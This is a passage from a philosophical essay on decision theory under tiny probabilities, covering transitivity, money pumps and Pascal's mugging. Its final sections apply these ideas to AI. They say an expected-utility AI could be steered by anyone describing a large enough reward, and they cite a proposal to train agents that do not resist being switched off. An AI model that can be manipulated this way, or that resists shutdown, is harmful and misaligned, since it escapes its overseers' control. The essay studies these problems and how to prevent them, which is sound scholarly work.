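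The general form of the view, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism, is that there is some improvement and some positive probability such that getting the improvement for certain is always preferable to shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This has to hold however far apart the two outcomes are and whatever their initial probabilities. Tarsney proves that it conflicts with three principles:

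- For every outcome, there is a better one.
- If one outcome is better than another, getting the first for certain is preferable to getting the second for certain.
- There are no cycles of preference.

To see why, suppose the improvement is one extra year of life and the probability is 1/4. (That is far too large to count as tiny, but it keeps the example short.) The table shows how many years someone would get in each of four equally likely circumstances.

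| Prospect | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Circumstance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step adds one year in every circumstance, then takes away five years in one of them. On the general view, each prospect is better than the one before, because a certain extra year outweighs a 1/4 chance of a loss, however large. But P4 gives four years for certain and P0 gives five, so P0 is better than P4, which completes the cycle. If the probability were one in a million, the same construction would use a million circumstances and lead from 1,000,001 years for certain to 1,000,000.

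Tarsney finds the first two principles almost impossible to deny and the ban on cycles extremely plausible, so he rejects the general view. Someone attracted to the third option could instead accept the cycle. But this example differs from the devil's tickets because five years is plainly better than four, while people can dispute whether the devil's last ticket is worse than the first. Each step looks attractive only because it ignores a loss in one circumstance, and by the last step there is a loss in every circumstance. It is more natural to conclude that the small losses mattered all along than that betterness is cyclic.

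However, the theorem doesn't refute the third option. A theory escapes Beckstead and Thomas's paradox if it is neither reckless nor timid, even if it doesn't satisfy the general view. The version of the threshold rule that leaves some tickets unranked is neither reckless nor timid and has no cycles.

Someone who wants to keep the general view could adopt what Tarsney calls quantile discounting. It orders each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares two prospects percentile by percentile. If one prospect has better outcomes over only a tiny range of percentiles and the other has better outcomes over a large enough range, the other prospect is better overall, however big the differences in the tiny range. Expected value could settle the remaining cases.

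Under this combined rule, a tiny chance of a prize never beats a sure payoff, because the prize puts its prospect ahead over only a tiny range. The rule also isn't timid, since a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a small enough fall in its probability. It depends only on the odds, unlike the likelier-winner and capped rules, which can rank two prospects with identical odds differently. This makes it one of the more attractive non-transitive rules, though it produces cycles.

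### Ignoring small probabilities

Tarsney mentions one consolation for people who accept cycles. If they ignore only probability differences smaller than 10^−15, the general view doesn't commit them to any cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, though they can easily end up with much shorter ones.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, examines the policy of ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The policy can't ignore every such outcome, since a lottery with enough tickets may have no outcome above the threshold. It therefore needs a more precise procedure, and Cibinel argues that any such procedure either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to cyclic preferences.

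Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) illustrates both problems. Tail discounting ignores the most extreme outcomes of each prospect, up to some small probability. It ranks saving 1,000 lives for certain above research with a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. But if there is an independent 1% chance that those 10^27 lives will exist anyway, outcomes that good are no longer improbable enough to ignore, and tail discounting ranks the research higher.

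Difference-making discounting avoids this by ignoring small probabilities of making a large difference to what would otherwise happen. It leads to the cycle, however. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the options are:

- $1,000,000 for certain
- a 95% chance of $1,000,000, plus $50 for certain
- a 90% chance of $1,000,000, plus $100 for certain

Someone who starts with the first option ignores the 5% fall in probability and prefers the second. They then prefer the third to the second for the same reason. But the third option is 10% less likely to provide the million than the first, which is too much to ignore, so they prefer to go back to the first.

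A smaller threshold doesn't lengthen this cycle. With a threshold of 10^−15, the same three-option cycle appears once the main prize is more than 10^15 times the bonus added at each step. Quantile discounting has the same problem if we use expected value to settle the comparisons it leaves open. So pointing out that cycles can be very long does little to defend a view that ignores tiny differences in probability but gives larger ones their full weight.

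### Leaving some options unranked

Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences. They could then decline to rank a sure good against a tiny chance of a vast one.

Handfield proposes a similar response to Temkin's example. He imagines someone who accepts most swaps from a longer, milder pain to a shorter, more intense one, but hesitates at two points. At one, this person can't decide between bad flu and a longer migraine, and a small bonus doesn't help them decide. Handfield suggests the two options are incomparable.

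There must be at least two such gaps. Suppose that deal 0 is better than deal 50,000 and that the only unranked neighbours are deals 700 and 701. Deal 700 is better than deal 0, deal 0 is better than deal 50,000, and deal 50,000 is better than deal 701. By transitivity, deal 700 is better than deal 701, which contradicts the assumption that they are unranked.

Handfield argues that it is easier to doubt one of the steps than to doubt transitivity, because the claim that every step is an improvement combines many separate judgements. This argument is less persuasive for the devil's tickets than for Temkin's example. The pains in Temkin's example vary in kind, but each of the devil's swaps offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% fall in probability, so it is hard to see why one swap would be an improvement and another would not.

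Leaving two neighbouring deals unranked, however many years the devil adds, counts as timidity, so incompleteness isn't a fourth way out of the paradox either. It is a milder kind of timidity, though. In the case of the distant galaxies, it permits people to try for the far larger number of lives but doesn't make trying the better option, so it won't satisfy anyone who finds it obvious that trying is better.

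Tarsney also describes how someone with incomplete preferences might choose among the five prospects in the table. They could start with only one preference, for P0 over P4, and treat each choice as creating a new preference. After swapping P0 for P1, P1 for P2 and P2 for P3, they are committed to ranking P3 at least as high as P0, and therefore above P4, so they refuse the last swap. They have acted on their dislike of chasing small probabilities for as long as they consistently could, though where they stop depends on the order of the offers.

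### Vagueness and Barrett's reply

Barrett responds to the chain of deals differently. He keeps transitivity because rejecting it has serious theoretical drawbacks and because some arguments for fanaticism don't rely on transitivity. Instead, he restricts the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, arguing that it holds only when both probabilities are too large to neglect.

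The boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, so the chain resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no single swap seems to make the probability negligible, but the last ticket's probability clearly is negligible. This explains why each swap looks like an improvement even though the last ticket looks worse than the first.

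This is an appealing account of our intuitions, but a theory with such a threshold is still timid. Vagueness only explains why nobody can identify the swap at which the premise fails. Beckstead and Thomas add that anyone who ignores probabilities below 0.00001 may still have to give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one, which seems hardly less reckless. They allow that a vague threshold might reduce this problem.

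Vagueness doesn't favour transitivity either, because someone who takes the third option can accept every swap and say it is vague which deal is the first that isn't better than the sure year. Handfield also warns that what vagueness implies for choice depends on what vagueness is. If it is only a kind of ignorance, one deal may be the best even though nobody can know which, and the problem becomes how to choose under uncertainty.

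Barrett leans towards difference-making discounting. It handles the case of the distant galaxies well, because lives that nobody here can affect make no difference to how the options compare. But he acknowledges that it faces a version of the devil's chain that vagueness can't prevent. Each time someone accepts a ticket, that ticket becomes the new baseline, and the next small fall in probability is again small enough to ignore. Eventually they hold a ticket that is almost worthless to them and would pay to return to the sure payoff. Although the ranking is transitive for any fixed baseline, the person's preferences cycle as the baseline moves.

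## How a non-transitive agent would act: money pumps, Pascal's mugging and AI

Suppose that an agent, human or artificial, always prefers the better of two prospects, and that "better" isn't transitive. The best-known worry is that other people could exploit this agent by repeatedly charging it for things it already had.

### A money pump on three tickets

Suppose an agent holds deal 0, the certain year of life, and follows the likelier-winner rule, which compares two prospects only by which is more likely to turn out better. It ranks deal 692 above deal 0 and deal 693 above deal 692, but it ranks deal 0 above deal 693, whose chance of success is just under one half.

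The devil offers the agent deal 692 in exchange for deal 0, and the agent accepts. He then offers deal 693 in exchange for deal 692, and the agent accepts that too. Finally, he offers to take back deal 693 and return deal 0 for a fee of one day of life. The agent agrees, because it still prefers 364 certain days to deal 693. It now has the deal it started with, minus a day, and the devil can repeat the cycle until almost nothing is left of the year.

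An agent that knew about all three offers in advance would avoid this. It would see that if it held deal 693, it would give up a day to swap it for deal 0, so accepting deal 693 would leave it with deal 0 minus a day. Deal 692 is better than that, so the agent would make the first swap, refuse the second and keep the day.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends a version of the money pump that works even against an agent with foresight. The devil asks for his fee at the start and tells the agent what he will do if it refuses.

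| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a day and the devil leaves | Deal 0 minus a day | Offer 2 |
| 2. Swap deal 0 for deal 693 | Deal 693 | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap deal 0 for deal 692 | Deal 692 | Deal 0 |

The agent reasons backwards from the third offer, which it would accept because it prefers deal 692 to deal 0. The second offer is therefore a choice between deal 693 and deal 692, and the agent would choose deal 693. That makes the first offer a choice between deal 0 minus a day and deal 693. The agent prefers deal 0 minus a day, so it accepts the first offer and loses the day, though it could have kept deal 0 without losing the day by refusing all three offers.

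Backward reasoning often relies on the doubtful assumption that the agent would still choose rationally, and expect itself to, after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their pump, the recommended choice is to pay at once, which ends the game, so they only need to assume that the agent trusts its own rationality at points it can reach without a mistake.

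The money pump works on cycles of any length. If an agent considers each of the devil's swaps an improvement but prefers deal 0 to deal 50,000, the devil can threaten to offer deal 50,000, then deal 49,999, and so on down to deal 1, and the agent will pay him to go away. If small changes in money don't break the cycle, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the agent pays more than a million dollars at the start.

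### Rankings without a cycle

None of this yet applies to someone who says that deal 0 and deal 693 are equally good, or that they can't be ranked against each other. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, but his argument for full transitivity does, and these two cases show why.

If the deals are equally good, slightly reducing deal 693 should make it worse than deal 0 but still better than deal 692. Since deal 692 is better than deal 0, this creates a cycle that the devil can exploit with a money pump. Gustafsson acknowledges that this step assumes a limited form of transitivity, so he also offers an argument that uses gambles over the three options and a dominance principle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that this second argument doesn't always work, because people's preferences can depend on the events that settle the gamble.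 His example is a climber who is indifferent between mountains of similar height but prefers the highest of three to the lowest. If the climber has this preference only when moderately fit, and finds all three equally dull when very fit and equally horrendous when unfit, then gambles on future fitness won't produce a cycle.

If the deals are unranked, making one slightly worse needn't make the other better than it, so no cycle appears. The agent might still swap deal 0 for deal 693 and then swap that for deal 0 minus a day, since its ranking permits both trades, but it doesn't require either. To force the loss, Gustafsson needs a further principle of caution, on which it is irrational to take a step that could leave you worse off and couldn't leave you better off.

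An agent with unranked options can defend itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson replies that once the better option is gone, it is hard to see why taking the worse one would be irrational. That reply isn't decisive, because the policy never makes an agent act against its strict preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent looks ahead.

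This defence is much less satisfactory without transitivity, though. Suppose an agent ranks deal 693 above deal 692 and deal 692 above deal 0, but leaves deals 693 and 0 unranked. It gives up deal 693 for a choice between the other two. The policy now rules out deal 692, because it is worse than deal 693, so the agent must take deal 0, even though it ranks deal 692 higher. Preferences that are incomplete but transitive are therefore easier to protect than non-transitive ones, even when the non-transitive ones contain no cycle.

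### Sticking to a plan

A more general reply is that a sensible agent makes a plan and keeps to it. Facing the devil's three offers, it would plan to refuse them all and would keep its year. The difficulty is that at the last offer it has to turn down deal 692 in favour of a ticket it ranks lower.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent could keep to a plan to refuse the last offer, and rejects them all. If the agent acts against its own preference, it is irrational at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the loss by giving up the preferences it was meant to defend. If it makes itself unable to accept the last offer, it uses an option that wasn't in the original problem. And if it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to a decision after the reasons for it no longer apply.

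Another defence, which Gustafsson credits to Arif Ahmed, is to avoid any step that could lead to an outcome the agent wouldn't pick if it could choose directly from everything available at the start. Such an agent would refuse the devil's upfront fee, since keeping deal 0 without the fee is plainly better. But Gustafsson has a pump for this agent too. The agent gets a one-third chance each of deals 0, 692 and 693, and knows that after the draw it can swap its ticket for one it prefers by giving up two days of life. It will always swap, which leaves it with the same odds as before, minus two days, so it does better to give up one day now to avoid the later offer. It wouldn't have picked either result at the start, so it cannot follow the policy.

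### What exploitation proves

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rational preference. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and he thinks it irrelevant how often anyone meets an exploiter. Someone who believes that *betterness* is cyclic can accept all of this, but they must then also accept that a rational agent can't always prefer the better of two prospects. That would be strange, but it isn't a contradiction.

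Some rival views are also vulnerable to money pumps. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that people who treat very small probabilities as zero can be pumped. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below 1% and otherwise maximises expected money. They hold a 1.5% chance of $100. If they win, they can swap the $100 for a 50% chance of $1 million, and they know they would. At the start, this gives them a 0.75% chance of the million, which they ignore. They will therefore pay ten cents now for a 1.5% chance of $100 without the later swap, although they could have had that chance for nothing by declining the swap.

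Sticking to a plan avoids this loss, but Kosonen argues that it commits the same people to terrible choices in other cases. Imagine a 98% chance of a trivial gain and a 2% chance of having to choose between nothing and a gamble. The gamble carries a 49% chance of disaster and otherwise yields the trivial gain. In advance, the disaster has a probability of 0.98%, so they ignore it and plan to gamble. If the choice arises, sticking to the plan means accepting a 49% chance of disaster for a trivial gain at most.

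Kosonen also notes that agents whose utilities have no upper limit are open to money pumps, because they violate extensions of the usual axioms to prospects with infinitely many outcomes. So exploitability counts against many reckless and timid theories as well as cyclic ones. But expected utility theory with an upper limit on value, which is a timid theory, escapes these pumps. Anyone who gives great weight to money pumps therefore has a reason to prefer that theory to giving up transitivity.

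### Every ticket at once

If the devil lays all 50,001 tickets on the table and lets a non-transitive agent take one, the obvious rule is to take a ticket only if no other is better. No ticket qualifies under the likelier-winner rule, because each of the first 50,000 is worse than the next one and the last is worse than deal 0.

Gustafsson discusses a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other available option beats both it and everything it beats. Deal 0, for example, beats deal 50,000 and every ticket that deal 50,000 beats, so the rule excludes deal 50,000, the last ticket. Applying the rule to every deal leaves deals 0 to 1,384. The riskiest of these still has a 25% chance of winning, so the agent avoids recklessness. But whichever ticket it picks, a better one was available.

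A ranking without cycles does worse here. Suppose someone accepts every swap as an improvement but ranks deal 50,000 as equal to deal 0, or leaves the two unranked. Every ticket except the last is then worse than the next one, and no ticket is better than the last. Under the obvious rule, they must take deal 50,000 and will almost certainly die that night. They aren't reckless by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, but they choose exactly as a reckless person would. The more permissive rule doesn't help much. When combined with the version of the threshold rule that leaves tickets unranked if their probabilities differ by more than 10%, it allows anything from deal 105 to deal 50,000 and forbids the sure year.

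This seems a more serious problem for the acyclic version of the third option than any money pump. Defenders of this version could say that it is sometimes permissible to choose a ticket even when a better one is available, but they would then need to say when.

### Pascal's mugging

In real life nobody offers the devil's tickets, but a stranger might promise a large reward. Kosonen traces the case known as Pascal's mugging to informal discussions, including a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and to a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hiller and Hasan (2023) retell the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000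 times the contents of the wallet, which makes the expected return 20 livres for 10. Whenever Pascal lowers the odds, the mugger raises the offer, and he finally claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension.

An AI designed to maximise expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because anyone could steer it by describing a large enough reward. Even without a mugger, it could find remote possibilities of large rewards on its own and spend its resources on them.

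One response is that bigger promises are less credible. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this by assigning a probability that falls in proportion to the number of happy days offered. The mugger then introduces his boss, who has enough colleagues silently making the same promise to raise the expected reward without limit again. Pascal can make the probability fall faster, but he has no independent reason to do so. Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply. Handing over the wallet might bring a vast reward, but so might keeping it, in countless ways nobody has mentioned, and if these possibilities are symmetric, they cancel out.

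That is a good answer to Pascal's mugger, but it doesn't help with the devil's tickets, because their probabilities are fixed and no opposing possibility balances them.

A non-transitive agent can turn the mugger down more directly. Under the likelier-winner rule, the agent keeps the wallet because doing so will almost certainly turn out better than handing it over, however much the mugger promises. The capped rule, which limits how much any gain can count, usually gives the same answer. Under that rule, the agent should pay only if the sum is a tiny share of everything the agent has, less than about twice the chance that the mugger is honest.

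### The Lifespan Dilemma and the patient mugger

The mugger could instead make many small offers. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines someone with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A trader offers, for a penny, to replace the number of years with 10 raised to that number, while multiplying the chance of survival by 0.999999. The victim agrees, and all later exchanges are free. After more than two billion exchanges, the victim has a one in 10^1000 chance of a lifespan too long to write down and will otherwise die within the hour. The trader then offers to restore the original 80% chance for another penny, and the victim pays.

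The dilemma has the same structure as the devil's tickets, including the money pump. Yudkowsky adapted it from an argument by Wei Dai, who had used only the two ends of the chain, as an objection to unlimited utility. Yudkowsky added the steps between them, which make it harder to simply reject the last gamble, because anyone who does so after liking every step has reversed their preferences. He admits that the dilemma confuses him. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky say that rejecting the final gamble seems to require either an upper limit on utility or giving up expected utility maximisation. Giving up transitivity is one way to give up expected utility maximisation, and an agent that does this and takes each offer as it comes would act like the victim who pays two pennies.

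An agent that looks ahead does much better. Suppose it follows the likelier-winner rule and knows that the devil will make 50,000 offers but will leave as soon as it refuses one. If it reached deal 49,308, it would accept every remaining offer, because deal 50,000 beats each of the 692 deals before it. But deal 49,307 beats deal 50,000, so the agent would stop if it reached deal 49,307. The same reasoning gives a stopping point every 693 deals, back to deal 104. The agent therefore accepts 104 swaps and ends up with a 90% chance of 10^104 years.

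That is an excellent result, but it depends on an irrelevant detail, the number of deals the devil has to offer. If he had 104 fewer, the stopping points would fall at deals 693 and 0, and the agent would refuse even the first swap. If the agent didn't know how many offers were coming, it couldn't do the calculation. The agent's foresight protects it from the patient mugger, but the devil exploits that same foresight when he asks for his fee up front.

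The patient mugger also has to be more credible than an ordinary mugger. The early tickets are nearly certain to win, so he has to convince his victim that he can deliver ten years, then a hundred, then a thousand. A stranger can't start this chain of trades with just a story about the Seventh Dimension.

### Designing an agent that ignores the mugger

Someone building an AI might want it to care about ever larger benefits without being open to mugging. They could find a level of utility that the agent has only a tiny chance of exceeding, say one in a trillion, and count everything above that level as equal to it. The agent would then accept gambles at ordinary odds but refuse similar ones at remote odds. Its ranking would still be transitive, because once the designer has fixed the cut-off, the agent maximises the expected value of a limited quantity. This makes it timid about anything beyond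 the cut-off.

It is harder to settle whether the design expresses what the designer values. Refusing to make a small sacrifice for a one in a trillion chance of some outcome implies that the outcome is worth less than a trillion times the sacrifice. A designer who agrees already had values with a limit, but one who thinks the outcome is worth more should object strongly when the agent passes up the chance. A designer who wants the agent to accept every small step towards the long shot but refuse the long shot is asking for non-transitive preferences, and has to deal with the problems with menus and money pumps described above.

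### Whether capable AI would have such preferences

Some people think that the question won't arise, because advanced AI will have transitive preferences whatever its designers intend. Bales sets out the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss. Highly capable systems would avoid such losses, so we should expect them to act as expected utility maximisers.

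This turns an argument about rationality into a prediction, and the prediction needs more support. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to meet an exploiter, but whether training or experience would remove a pattern of preferences depends heavily on that likelihood. The pressure to change also varies with the pattern. Cyclic preferences expose an agent to loss whether or not its other preferences are complete. An agent with unranked options but transitive strict preferences can protect itself without losing anything, so the threat of exploitation gives it little reason to rank those options. But it could sometimes gain by committing in advance to certain trades, and those commitments would in effect complete its preferences.

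Incomplete preferences may even be useful. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Thornley proves that, together with other conditions, this makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time. The aim is for the agent to do useful work without resisting being switched off. The proposal gives up completeness, though, and doesn't show that cyclic preferences would be similarly useful.

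An AI whose preferences cycled only among prospects like the devil's tickets would be hard to exploit, since an exploiter would need to be able to supply lifespans of 10^692 years. But the simple non-transitive rules also produce cycles among ordinary gambles. Anyone with the three dice from the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox could sell one die after another to an agent that follows the likelier-winner rule, charging a small fee each time, until the agent ran out of money.
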